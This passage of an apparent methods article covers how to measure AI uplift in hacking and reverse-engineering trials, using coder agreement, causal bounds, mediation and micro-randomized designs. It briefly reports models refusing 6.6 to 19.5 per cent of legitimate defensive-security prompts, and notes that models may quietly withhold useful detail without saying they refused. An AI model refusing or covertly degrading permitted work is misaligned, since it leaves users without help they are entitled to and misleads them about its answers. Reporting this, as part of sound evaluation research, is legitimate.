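where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The allowance matters when one class is very common. Suppose two coders each class 90 per cent of commands as having no link. They would agree on 82 per cent of commands even if they assigned the classes at random, so an observed agreement of 91 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.5.

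Two people can still agree on a class and both be wrong. They might both class `ls -la` as copied because it follows the reply so closely, even if the participant didn't copy it. Paste records provide an independent check on the copied classes, but there is no comparable check on whether a participant followed an idea from the reply.

Tompkins and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify all 142,526 queries. They gave it the definitions, examples, the tutor's reply and the student's terminal context, and compared its labels with those the human coders had already settled on for 1,500 queries. Over eight rounds, they tested it on a random 500 of these queries, reviewed the disagreements and revised the prompt. Its kappa with the human labels reached 0.82, almost as high as the agreement between the two human coders.

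This figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the same 1,500 queries were used to improve the prompt and to test it. With random draws of 500, about 94 per cent of the queries in the final round would have appeared in an earlier round. The researchers cleared the model's context between rounds, but the revised prompt still reflected what they had learned from those queries. Testing the prompt on human-coded queries set aside until the end would be fairer.

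Agreement also varied by type and was lowest for requests for a full solution (0.73) and queries from students who were stuck (0.75). Coding either type requires judging what the student wanted. Coding an uplift trial involves many similar judgements, such as whether a reply proposed a step or only mentioned it in passing, so the overall kappa could be good even if agreement is poor for the classes that matter most. Researchers should report agreement for each class and correct the totals for the model's errors, as they would for a text matcher.

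For now, it is reasonable to have two people code a sample without knowing which participants succeeded, have a language model code the rest, and have people review the cases the model labels undecidable. A random sample will contain too few examples of the rare classes to test how well they are coded. The solution-request figure is based on only 15 of 500 queries, and if participants reject suggestions as rarely as they appeared to in the competition, a random sample of 500 suggestions would include fewer than five rejections. Researchers can find more rejections by also sampling suggestions that were not followed by a matching command.

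## Influence that leaves no matching command

In the invented session, the participant ran `base64 -d` less than two minutes after the AI suggested looking for encoded text, so coders could class the command as an idea followed. If the participant had used the same advice three hours later on another machine, coders would probably have found no link. Text matching misses this kind of influence, as well as influence that produces no command, such as a warning that saves someone an hour.

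### Traces and rival explanations

| Influence | Trace it might leave | Another explanation for the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| A concept learned early and used later | A reply explains the concept, and the participant applies it hours afterwards in a command of their own | They already knew it, or read about it on a web page |
| A plan followed with other tools | The participant takes the steps in the order a reply gave, but with different programs | Most people take those steps in that order |
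| A dead end avoided | A reply advises against an approach, and the participant drops it or never tries it | They had lost interest in it, or had never considered it |
| Confidence to continue | A participant who had almost stopped typing starts working again after an encouraging reply | They had just noticed something promising in the output |
| Wrong advice | The participant pursues a suggestion that doesn't work, then goes back to an earlier approach | They would have made the same mistake alone, or they carried out sound advice badly |
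| A refusal | The participant rewords the request, asks for less, or leaves the chat | The first request was unclear, or they were about to move on |

The records sometimes show which explanation is more likely. A participant who asks "what is Base64?" probably didn't know, but one who decoded a file before the reply arrived clearly did. For a plan, researchers can check how often the same sequence of steps appears in the control arm, as they would for a single command.

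Avoided dead ends are harder to find because they leave no commands in the log. Researchers can compare the trial arms instead. If half the control participants spend time on a hopeless approach and only a tenth of those in the AI arm do, the assistant probably steered some people away from it, but the comparison doesn't show which ones.

Confidence may be part of the "onboarding" uplift that Aguirre and colleagues found among novices. Schachner and Wachter (2026) describe a similar effect in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* One of them, an undergraduate with no hacking experience, worked through CTF challenges with an agent framework for almost a year and kept notes. From her written reflections, they conclude that the AI gave her overview, structure and guidance, which made the early stages less demanding. This help would not necessarily lead to a matching command. However,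 this is one person's account of her own learning, and she had about six years' experience in operating and engineering computer systems.

### A study of reverse engineering

The most useful evidence on this problem comes from reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, February 2026) recorded 48 people doing this work for a total of 109 hours. Half called themselves experts, with about six years' experience on average, and half called themselves novices, with about two.

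Each participant examined two programs of similar difficulty, one with a language model and one without. The researchers randomised both the order of the programs and which one came with the model. This avoids the main weakness of Meta's study, where everyone worked without the model first.

Participants worked in a browser-based virtual machine containing IDA Pro, a tool that turns a compiled program back into something close to source code. They couldn't run the programs. The platform recorded their clicks, the functions (named blocks of code) they opened, and the names they changed. In the assisted session, they could use a right-click menu to make six kinds of request to the model, such as summarising a function, renaming its variables or looking for vulnerabilities, and could also type questions in a chat box.

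Participants used the model 1,517 times, or about 32 times per assisted session. Summaries accounted for 625 of these uses and the chat box for only 75. The models, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how much newer ones would help.

At the end of each session, participants explained in writing how someone could obtain the flag. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and agreed on every point in 82 of 96 cases. Basque and colleagues divide the score by the minutes spent and call the result the understanding rate.

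Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without the model and 0.07 with it, an increase of about 98 per cent when calculated from the unrounded rates. Experts' rate did not change significantly. Novices with the model did not score at a significantly different rate from experts, but with 24 people in each group, this doesn't establish that the rates were equal.

Elsewhere, Basque and colleagues give novices' rate without the model as 0.06, which would make the gain much smaller. That figure seems to include assisted sessions too, because the understanding scores they report with it equal the averages for all sessions.

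Participants also decided when to stop, so a higher rate alone doesn't show whether novices understood more or finished sooner. For example, someone who scores 2 points in 20 minutes has a rate of 0.10 points per minute, while someone who scores 7 in 100 minutes has a rate of 0.07.

The experts' average did not change with the model, but they divided their time differently. They spent significantly less time on four functions that implemented standard algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, and more on two that were specific to the program. A search for matching text would not detect this shift.

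Delayed learning could also have affected the comparison. Basque and colleagues argue that the two programs were too different for experience with one to help with the other, but both contained encryption and other standard algorithms. A novice who learned from the model how encryption looks in compiled code could have used that knowledge an hour later in the unassisted session. The study would then count the model's help as unassisted skill and underestimate the gain from using the model. Comparing unassisted scores between people who had the model first and people who had it second would test for this.

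### Names that participants wrote themselves

Compiling a program usually removes the names and comments that explain its code. When people reverse engineer the program, they write new ones, which Basque and colleagues call artifacts. With the model, the average number of artifacts per program rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices.

Participants who made more artifacts by hand tended to have higher understanding scores, but there was no such correlation for artifacts the model created directly. This does not show that the model's contribution was mostly clutter, because the researchers counted an artifact as the model's only if the model had inserted it. That count excluded anything a participant wrote by hand after reading a reply.

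Suppose a function has the meaningless name `sub_4012`. The participant asks the model for a summary, reads that the function decodes Base64, and renames it `decode_base64`. Because the participant typed the new name, the study counts it as handmade, even though the model may have supplied the whole idea. If this happened often, some of the correlation between handmade artifacts and understanding would reflect the model's help.

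Participants named a function by hand immediately after a model's summary 154 times, and those who did this more often tended to have higher understanding rates (a correlation of 0.40). This happened only about three times per assisted session, so it can't account for most of the handmade artifacts. But because the count covers only consecutive actions, it would miss someone who read a summary, checked two other functions and then came back to rename the first. Many more handmade names could therefore have drawn on a summary.

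Other explanations fit the same sequence. The participant may have already worked out the function's purpose and asked for a summary to confirm it. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name helps people understand code because it makes them commit to an interpretation. It is just as plausible that understanding a function makes it easier to name.

Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by using three categories instead of two: names the model inserted, names a participant wrote after reading a reply about that function, and names a participant wrote with no earlier reply about it. The same division would work for commands in an uplift trial. The middle category would separate possible influence from independent work, though it wouldn't prove influence.

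### Time lost to wrong advice

Three participants in the reverse-engineering study reported a nonexistent vulnerability that the model had suggested. Each spent at least 231 per cent more time than average on the relevant function. For a function that normally took five minutes, that would be at least 11 extra minutes.

Participants made at least one error in 20 of the 96 written explanations, but half of those 20 came from sessions without the model. Only the three invented vulnerabilities trace back to the model's suggestions. EURECOM, one of the institutions involved, makes the problem sound much more common in its summary of the study. The paper doesn't support its claim that participants pursued false leads from the model in about 20 per cent of sessions.

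Use of the vulnerability search was also associated with lower understanding scores. Bad suggestions may have caused this, but people who were stuck may also have been more likely to try the feature. Repeated questions are hard to interpret for the same reason. The ten participants with the highest understanding rates asked the model an average of 1.71 questions per function, compared with 3.43 for the bottom ten, but nine of the bottom ten were novices, who probably had more reason to ask again.

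To measure the time lost to bad advice in an uplift trial, coders can mark when a participant first acts on a piece of advice and when they abandon it. An expert then judges whether the advice was wrong, given the information the model had. Sound advice that failed because of a typing mistake shouldn't count, and neither should a sensible test that found nothing.

Coders should also record participants' own wrong turns, in both arms. Schachner and Wachter counted failed strategies and measured the time spent on each, a method that would work with or without an assistant. Suppose participants in the AI arm lose an average of 50 minutes to wrong turns, 30 of them because of the model's advice, while control participants lose 40. Having the assistant then added only ten minutes of lost time overall. The other 20 minutes lost to the model's advice may have replaced mistakes that participants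 would have made alone.

### Refusals and rewording

A refusal is easier to find than wrong advice because it appears in the chat transcript. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of the prompts overall, with rates from 6.6 to 19.5 per cent.

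These figures are probably too high. The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. In a sample of 200 responses, the software labelled 50 per cent as refusals, while human reviewers labelled 35 per cent. The rates in an attack exercise could also be quite different. Since each record contains only one prompt and one reply, the data don't show how much time students lost or what they tried next.

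With a joined record, researchers could measure the time from a refusal until the participant gets a usable answer or makes progress another way. The time control participants take on the same step is a better comparison than the time that usually follows an answered request, because models may refuse most often at steps that are also technically harder.

The participant may also learn something during the lost time. After a refusal, they might read a manual and learn enough to write the next five commands without the model's help. The log would show a delay followed by independent work, although the refusal had influenced both. Vague replies need checking as well, since a model may leave out the useful detail without saying it has refused.

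### Asking participants to think aloud

Participants can think aloud while they work, which may reveal that a command came from an explanation they read hours earlier. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that thinking aloud changes people's thinking only if the instructions make them talk about things they wouldn't otherwise have paid attention to. Saying "I'm looking for backup files" should therefore be harmless, but explaining why could change what a participant does next.

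Later experiments largely support the distinction. A meta-analysis of 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants found practically no difference in performance between people who thought aloud and people who worked in silence (r = −0.03). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than the silent participants. All the methods tended to lengthen tasks, which matters in a trial that has a time limit or measures speed.

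Researchers should ask participants to think aloud, saying whatever comes to mind, and avoid questions such as "Why did you trust that reply?" Both arms need the same instructions. If only a random subset of each arm thought aloud, researchers could check whether doing so changed the results.

Thinking aloud could also change what the assistant does, if participants start typing more of their reasoning into the chat. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had people solve board-game puzzles with an assistant. Messages in which they reasoned aloud had less than half the odds of getting a direct answer. When the researchers rewrote real messages as direct requests for the next move and sent them to the model, it gave direct answers more often. Participants should therefore speak their comments into a microphone and use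 the chat as they normally would.

Reporting after the task avoids these effects, as *Don't Leave Me Alone* (2018) points out, but it depends on memory. In *The AI Memory Gap*, 184 participants tried to recall after a week where their ideas had come from, and they often got it wrong. When the AI had helped with an idea and the participant had written the sentence about it alone, the odds of correctly remembering the idea's source were 95 per cent lower than for work done entirely alone. Someone who would otherwise have been right 90 per cent of the time would be right about 31 per cent of the time. Trial participants who use their own commands to carry out a model's plan are in a very similar position, which is another reason to ask them soon after the session.

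### Short knowledge checks

A quiz after the session can test whether participants learned a concept. Suppose 20 per cent of each arm could recognise Base64 before the session, and afterwards 70 per cent of the AI arm and 50 per cent of the control arm can. The control arm gained 30 percentage points from the challenge and its own searches, while the AI arm gained 50, so access to the assistant added about 20 points.

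Asking about Base64 beforehand would prompt participants to look for it. Since random assignment makes the arms similar at the start, researchers can skip the first quiz and compare only the final scores. The comparison wouldn't show when a particular person learned the concept, or from which source. A few questions about unrelated topics would help show whether one arm happened to know more.

Researchers can't assume that participants in the AI arm will learn more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments with conflicting results. In one, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz than those who learned it without AI. In another, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In a third, participants with AI wrote better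 essays but showed no detectable difference in knowledge.

### A later task without the assistant

A second challenge tests whether participants can use what they learned. It should require the same ideas as the first but have a different solution, and both arms should attempt it without AI. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of 58 participants, reports a learning effect when people moved from working with a model to working alone on phishing or intrusion detection. People also improve with practice, so a trial must compare the assisted arm with the control arm to measure how much of such a gain comes from the assistant.

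Larger experiments outside security have found no gain or a loss. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, with or without an assistant, then removed the assistant for the last three. In their better-controlled experiment, with 585 participants after exclusions, people who had used the assistant solved 71 per cent of those three problems, compared with 77 per cent in the control group.

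The assisted group also skipped more problems (10 per cent against 7), but the difference wasn't significant. An earlier experiment found a larger difference (20 per cent against 11). However, it excluded people who solved too few of the first 12 problems, and weak participants in the assisted group could avoid exclusion by getting answers from the assistant. The evidence that assistance makes people give up sooner is therefore weaker than the evidence that it lowers their scores.

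The result also varied with how people said they had used the assistant. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, and those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. Self-selection could explain part of this gap. People who had the assistant but reported not using it at all solved 89 per cent, well above the control group, which had no assistant. They were probably more capable or more motivated, even though the groups had not differed significantly on three easy problems at the start.

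In a study by Li and colleagues, people who played a game of Othello with an assistant finished with about 27 of the 64 discs on average, compared with 22 for people playing alone. In two later games without the assistant, the groups differed by only a quarter of a disc, which wasn't statistically significant. People who had used the assistant still rated their success in those later games more highly, so a questionnaire about confidence would be a poor measure of learning.

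People who more often asked the assistant for solutions did better while they had it (a rank correlation of 0.38) and worse afterwards without it (−0.22). Reasoning aloud in the chat was unrelated to the assisted result but was correlated with better play afterwards (0.36). These are correlations, so people who reason aloud may just be more engaged with the game.

In an uplift trial, a participant can do poorly on the second challenge even if the assistant contributed a lot to the first. Someone who pasted every command might finish the first challenge but be unable to do the second, because the model had done nearly all the work. Another participant might finish both, either because they learned from the model or because they already knew enough.

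## How much progress can be credited to the assistant

Suppose a trial has 100 people in each arm, and 40 finish the challenge with the assistant and 30 without it. According to the linked records, 32 of the 40 finishers in the AI arm copied the command that led them to the flag from one of the assistant's replies. The copied share is 80 per cent, but uplift is only 40 minus 30, or 10 percentage points.

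The figures differ so much because people who could write a command themselves often copy it anyway. In the control arm, 30 people reached the flag without a model. Because assignment was random, the AI arm probably included about as many people who could have done the same, and many of them presumably pasted the command to save time.

Uplift can change while the copied share stays the same. If 40 control participants had finished, uplift would be zero and the copied share would still be 80 per cent. An assistant can also produce uplift without any copying, by explaining an idea that participants carry out with commands they write themselves.

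*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stating a result as the change that AI access caused in a particular group of people, compared with a named alternative. Researchers can't state the copied share this way because it involves no comparison with people who lacked access.

The uplift estimate is also uncertain in a trial of this size. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about −3 to +23 points, and a trial with 100 people per arm would detect a true gain of 10 points only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 350 people per arm, or about 600 at the stricter significance threshold of 0.005 that the guidelines recommend for new causal claims. Treating 40 and 30 per cent as exact at first makes it easier to see what the completion rates imply.

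### How many finishers needed the assistant

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have happened without its supposed cause, given that both happened. In a trial, this is the share of people who finished the task in the AI arm but would have failed without AI access.

Every participant belongs to one of four types, depending on what they would do with and without the assistant. The table shows two mixtures of these types that both produce completion rates of 40 and 30 per cent.

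| Type of participant | Fewest people needed the assistant | Most people needed the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes either way | 30 | 0 |
| Finishes only with the assistant | 10 | 40 |
| Finishes only without it | 0 | 30 |
| Fails either way | 60 | 30 |

Let $a$ be the share of people who finish either way, $h$ the share who finish only with the assistant, and $b$ the share who finish only without it. The completion rates give

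$$a + h = 0.40, \qquad a + b = 0.30, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = 0.10 + b.$$

Since $b$ can't be negative, $h$ is at least 0.10. It can't exceed 0.40, the share who finished with the assistant. Dividing by 0.40 shows that at least 25 per cent of the finishers needed the assistant, and at most 100 per cent. For completion rates $p_1$ with the assistant and $p_0$ without it, Tian and Pearl's general bounds are

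$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{p_1}.$$

The share reaches its upper bound only if access stopped every person who would have finished alone. This is very unlikely, but completion rates can't rule it out. If access never prevents anyone from finishing, an assumption called monotonicity, then $b$ is zero and the share is exactly 25 per cent.

The monotonicity assumption may not hold in a hacking trial, because wrong advice or a series of refusals can use up the time someone needed to finish. If access stopped five people who would have finished alone, 15 others must have needed it to finish for the uplift to be the same 10 points, and the share rises to 37.5 per cent. Any harm of this kind makes 25 per cent an underestimate.

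The copied commands don't identify the people who needed help. Under monotonicity, ten of the 40 finishers needed the assistant. Eight finishers didn't copy the deciding command, and anywhere from none to all of them could be among those ten. So between two and ten of the 32 who did copy it (6 to 31 per cent) needed the assistant.

Tian and Pearl point out that courts have often treated a doubling of risk as the test of legal responsibility. If a cause doubles the rate of an outcome, the probability that it was necessary in any given case is at least one half. The ratio here is only 1.33, below that threshold. A small uplift in percentage points can still mean that most of the people who succeeded needed the assistant. On the hardest four-step chain in the earlier example, completion rises from 0.8 to 2.6 per cent, an uplift of less than two points, but at least 68 per cent of the finishers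 needed the assistant.

These bounds also have sampling error. With 100 people per arm, the 95 per cent interval for the lower bound of 25 per cent runs from zero to about 49 per cent.

### Narrowing the bounds

Information about participants can narrow the range, as Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, showed. Suppose half of each arm are experienced and half are novices:

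| | Experienced | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| People in each arm | 50 | 50 |
| Finished with the assistant | 31 | 9 |
| Finished without it | 28 | 2 |
| Fewest finishers who needed it | 3 | 7 |
| Most finishers who needed it | 22 | 9 |

Since 28 of the 50 experienced control participants finished alone, at most 22 of the 50 experienced participants in the AI arm could have needed the assistant to finish. Perhaps only three of the 31 who finished did need it, compared with at least seven of the nine novices who finished. Across both groups, between 10 and 31 of the 40 finishers needed the assistant, or 25 to 78 per cent.

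Researchers should measure experience before they assign people to arms, because the assistant could change how skilled someone looks afterwards. When groups are small, a few people's results can shift these bounds substantially. If four novices in the control arm had finished instead of two, the minimum for novices would fall from seven to five.

*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds using partial knowledge of which events influence others. Any improvement depends on that knowledge being right.

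### Comparing heavy and light users

Within the AI arm, people choose how much to ask the assistant, and stuck people ask more, so comparing those who used it a lot with those who barely used it can misstate its effect. The table divides the same 100 participants by experience and use.

| | Heavy users who finished | Light users who finished |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 7 of 10 (70%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
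| Novices | 8 of 40 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Everyone | 15 of 50 (30%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

Heavy users of the assistant did ten points better than light users with the same experience, but 20 points worse overall, because most of them were novices. An analyst who saw only the overall result might conclude that the assistant hurt performance.

Skilled people also ask better questions, which creates the opposite error of crediting the assistant for their skill. In the university competition, participants with more AI experience succeeded in more of their tasks, but they may have been better at hacking too. The number of prompts can depend on the result, because people who get past the first step have more to ask about and people who finish early stop asking.

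Adjusting for earlier performance helps only if the earlier test measures the relevant skill. In a study of fraction problems by Liu and colleagues, people who had mainly asked the assistant for answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final problems than on a pretest, while people who said they hadn't used it scored 11 points higher. But the pretest had only three problems, each with one step, and the final problems each took three steps. People with equal pretest scores could still differ greatly in their ability to solve the harder problems, and those with more ability might have had less reason to ask for answers. Liu and colleagues warn that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

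Comparing uplift between groups defined before the trial avoids this problem but takes many more people. Detecting a 10-point difference in uplift between novices and experienced participants would take about 2,800 people, four times as many as detecting a 10-point uplift overall.

### Groups defined by what people would do

Principal stratification, a method from causal statistics, groups people by what they would do under each assignment and compares results within those groups. Whether someone would open the chat if they had it is a trait they have before the trial starts, so random assignment spreads it evenly across the arms. Researchers can't observe this trait in the control arm, where nobody has the chat, but they can sometimes work out the average result for the people there who would have opened it.

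Suppose 20 people in the AI arm never opened the chat, and eight of them finished. These are the eight finishers who didn't copy the deciding command. The other 80 people opened the chat, and 32 of them finished. Both groups have a completion rate of 40 per cent, so a comparison within the AI arm suggests that using the assistant made no difference.

The control arm should also contain about 20 people who would never have opened the chat, about eight of whom finished. That leaves 22 of the 30 control finishers among the 80 people who would have used the assistant. Their completion rate without it was 27.5 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for users in the AI arm, so uplift among users was 12.5 percentage points.

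This calculation assumes that access to the assistant makes no difference to people who never open the chat. That could be wrong if knowing that help was available kept someone working longer. The calculation also assumes that nobody in the control arm used AI.

Researchers can't do the same calculation for copying, because they would have to assume that access to the assistant made no difference to anyone who copied nothing. Some of those people may have read an explanation and written their own command.

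The method also helps with speed comparisons that include only finishers, such as the one in the RAND trial. If access to the assistant never prevented anyone from finishing, 30 of the 40 finishers in the example's AI arm would have finished without it, but nobody knows which 30. Suppose ten of the 40 took one hour, 20 took two hours and ten took three. The average for those 30 must lie between that of the fastest 30 (1 hour 40 minutes) and that of the slowest 30 (2 hours 20 minutes). If control finishers averaged three hours, the assistant saved those 30 an average of between 40 and 80 minutes.

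*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines effects for decisions where a person follows an algorithm's recommendation when they see it but would have disagreed with it if working alone. These decisions are especially relevant to joined records. In a hacking trial, the equivalent would be steps that a participant takes only because the model proposed them. The formal analysis covers algorithms that recommend a single decision, not chat models whose answers depend on what people type.

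### Baselines for each step

The completion rate of the whole challenge doesn't show where the assistant helped. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues for measuring success at several key points along a task instead of making a single yes-or-no judgement about uplift. Suppose the challenge has three steps:

| Step | Passed with the assistant | Passed without it | Pass rate among those who reached it, with the assistant | Pass rate among those who reached it, without it |
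|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 50 | 36 | 63% | 60% |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 80% | 83% |

The counts in the second and third columns compare everyone in one arm with everyone in the other, so only access to the assistant or chance could make them differ. They also give tighter bounds at the first step: between 25 and 50 per cent of the people who passed it with the assistant needed the assistant to pass, because 60 per cent of the control arm passed without it.

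The assistant may have helped with more than step 1, even though the last two columns seem to show otherwise, because those columns compare different kinds of people. About 20 of the 80 people who reached step 2 in the AI arm wouldn't have got there alone, and they were probably weaker on average. If eight of those 20 passed step 2, then 42 of the other 60 did, or 70 per cent, which is ten points higher than the control arm's 60 per cent.

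To avoid this, researchers can randomly choose some participants in both arms to start at step 2 or step 3, and give them the results of the earlier steps. They can then estimate uplift for each step by comparing the arms at each starting point. If a trial divides 100 people per arm equally among three starting points, each comparison has only about 33 people per arm, and the interval around the estimate is about 1.7 times as wide as it would be with all 100. Starting later also changes what people know. Someone who receives a list of machines hasn't spent an hour learning about the network, and has no earlier chat for the model to use as context.

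Completion times need similar care because people who never finish a step don't have one. Wan and colleagues kept unfinished phases in the calculation by plotting the share of all started phases that participants completed within a given number of minutes. They found that the phases novices may have completed faster with the model wouldn't have taken them much longer without it. When a step is faster with the model, times without the model can show whether it removed an obstacle or just saved a few minutes.

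### Mediation analysis

Mediation analysis divides the total effect of access into a part that works through some intermediate event, called a mediator, and a part that works in other ways. In the example, passing step 1 could be the mediator. Let $Y(a, m)$ be a participant's result if their access is $a$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) and their result on step 1 is $m$, and let $M(a)$ be their step 1 result with access $a$. Then

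$$\underbrace{E[Y(1,M(1))] - E[Y(0,M(0))]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{E[Y(1,M(1))] - E[Y(1,M(0))]}_{\text{through step 1}} + \underbrace{E[Y(1,M(0))] - E[Y(0,M(0))]}_{\text{other ways}}.$$

The term $E[Y(1,M(0))]$ is what the completion rate would be if people had the assistant but did only as well on step 1 as they would have without it. No participant is ever in this situation, so researchers have to rely on assumptions to estimate it.

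In both arms, half of the people who passed step 1 finished (40 of 80 with the assistant and 30 of 60 without it). A simple analysis would apply that rate to the 60 people who would have passed step 1 anyway, and estimate that 30 of them would finish with the assistant. All ten points of uplift would then have come from more people passing step 1.

But this assumes that the 20 people who passed step 1 only because of the assistant were as likely to finish as everyone else. If only five of them finished, then 35 of the other 60 did, compared with 30 finishers in the control arm. In that case, five points came from getting more people past step 1 and five from help with later steps.

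Researchers randomly assign access to the assistant, but this doesn't make passing step 1 random. Mediation analysis therefore requires them to measure everything that affects both passing step 1 and finishing, such as skill. It also normally requires that access doesn't change any of those shared causes. If the assistant's replies are encouraging, they could make participants more persistent, which would violate this requirement because persistence helps with every step.

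A skill test before the session makes the analysis more believable. Researchers can also recalculate the split for different guesses about how weak the extra 20 people were. If the results range from none of the uplift to all of it, the split can't be determined from the data. Randomly giving some participants the answer to step 1 provides better evidence about that step, although receiving an answer isn't quite the same as working it out with an assistant.

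### Delaying or withholding replies

Researchers can better estimate the effect of a particular reply by randomly deciding whether to show it. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015) proposes a design for health apps in which software randomises a treatment perhaps hundreds or thousands of times for each person. In a hacking trial, the software could randomly show the reply to the first request in each episode or hold it back for ten minutes.

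The software should generate and save the withheld replies too. Wang and Baiocchi call this silent deployment, and it lets researchers check whether people take a suggested step without seeing the suggestion. Suppose participants enter the suggested command within ten minutes after 85 per cent of the replies they see and 40 per cent of those they don't. Showing the reply increases the command's use by 45 percentage points. So at least 53 per cent of the matches after a visible reply (45 divided by 85) wouldn't have happened within ten minutes without it, whereas a text matcher would have counted all the matches as copied.

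*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), a closely related study of therapy students, found that AI feedback raised the share of responses they revised from 50 to 88 per cent. Most revisions combined the student's wording with the AI's alternative. This is good evidence that the feedback prompted changes, but it doesn't show that the students became better therapists. Some participants also never received the session-level reflections they had been randomly assigned, so a hacking trial should record whether each of the assistant's replies could have reached the participant.

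The design needs many requests but fewer people, because each person can make several. Suppose 50 per cent of participants complete the current step within 15 minutes when they see a reply, and 40 per cent do when the reply is withheld. If each reply has an even chance of being withheld, a trial needs about 770 requests for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. A hundred people could provide these with eight requests each. Withholding only a fifth of the replies would be less disruptive but would need about 1,190 requests. Both figures assume that requests are independent, but requests from the same person aren't.

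Researchers planning a real trial can use the sample-size formula in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026), which covers yes-or-no results with several treatment options, such as showing, delaying and withholding a reply. The formula would need to be extended further to test whether replies help novices more than experts.

*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) calls this result a causal excursion effect, which is the effect of briefly departing from the usual treatment, averaged over what has already happened to people. In a hacking trial, it is the effect of one reply on someone who has an assistant for the rest of the session. Researchers can't add up these effects to get total uplift, because an early explanation may make a later reply unnecessary.

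### How interruptions change the assistance

Delayed replies can change how much people trust the assistant's answers and how often they prompt it. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (2026) collected comments from people who had waited for answers. Of these comments, 45 per cent described little or no effect, but 31 per cent attributed the delay to the AI thinking, which could make people trust the answer more. One person tried to use fewer prompts. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) likewise reports that long waits made people less likely to keep asking.

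Participants who expect interruptions may also save replies in their own notes, ask for several steps at once, or use a private AI account. Researchers should therefore interrupt replies only in a third arm, so that the comparison between the AI and control arms still measures ordinary assistance. They should also tell participants in that arm beforehand that the assistant will sometimes be unavailable.

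A less disruptive design randomises whole tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each coding task and found that developers were about 20 per cent slower when they could use it. A hacking trial could randomise which challenges each participant can use the assistant for. This would leave conversations intact, but it would estimate the assistant's effect on a whole challenge rather than on each command, and participants could carry what they learn from one challenge to the next.

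Wang and Baiocchi show how this carry-over can bias a trial that randomises each decision. In one of their models, people become more willing to follow advice the more they have received. Over a long trial, the bias in the estimated effect of constant assistance approaches

$$-(1-p)(2\mu - 1)\beta,$$

where $p$ is the share of decisions with advice, $\mu$ is the share of advice that is correct, and $\beta$ is how much full exposure increases the chance of following it. If 90 per cent of the advice is correct, $\beta$ is 0.2 and people see half of it, the trial underestimates the effect by eight percentage points. If they see 90 per cent of it, the error falls to 1.6 points.

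The bias can also go the other way. In the study of fraction problems, people who lost their assistant without warning did worse than people who had never had one. If the same happens in a hacking trial, participants will do worse after a reply is withheld than they would have done without any assistant, so replies will seem more useful than they are.

### Giving or removing access partway through

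Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that separates these effects. Some people always have assistance and some never do, while others gain or lose it at random times. Here is a simplified version with two halves and invented results:

| First half | Second half | Completed a task in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Assistant | 50% |
| No assistant | No assistant | 35% |
| No assistant | Assistant | 45% |
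| Assistant | No assistant | 30% |

Constant access raises second-half completion by 15 points compared with no access. New access raises it by 10, so experience with the assistant accounts for the other 5. People who lose the assistant do 5 points worse than those who never had it, which Wang and Baiocchi would call a negative skilling effect. A researcher who compared only people who kept the assistant with people who lost it would find a 20-point difference and overestimate the benefit of constant access.

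Splitting participants into four groups leaves fewer people in each comparison. With 200 people in four equal groups, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 20 points, compared with 14 in a two-group trial. Switching access halfway through also changes the assistance, because people who gain access then have to explain the work they have already done.

In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing trust in advice, their design estimated the average effect of constant assistance more accurately than randomising each decision did, but only in large enough trials. It needed about 175 people when $\beta$ was 0.2, 833 when it was 0.1 and 3,678 when it was 0.05. The uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants, so most would be too small to benefit unless the carry-over was strong. However, only the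 design that changes access partway through can directly measure how people perform after losing the assistant.

### Dividing credit for joint work

None of these designs gives a percentage of the work that belongs to the assistant. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, does. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time, calculates how much each adds on joining, and averages this over every possible order. For a set $N$ of $n$ contributors, contributor $i$ receives

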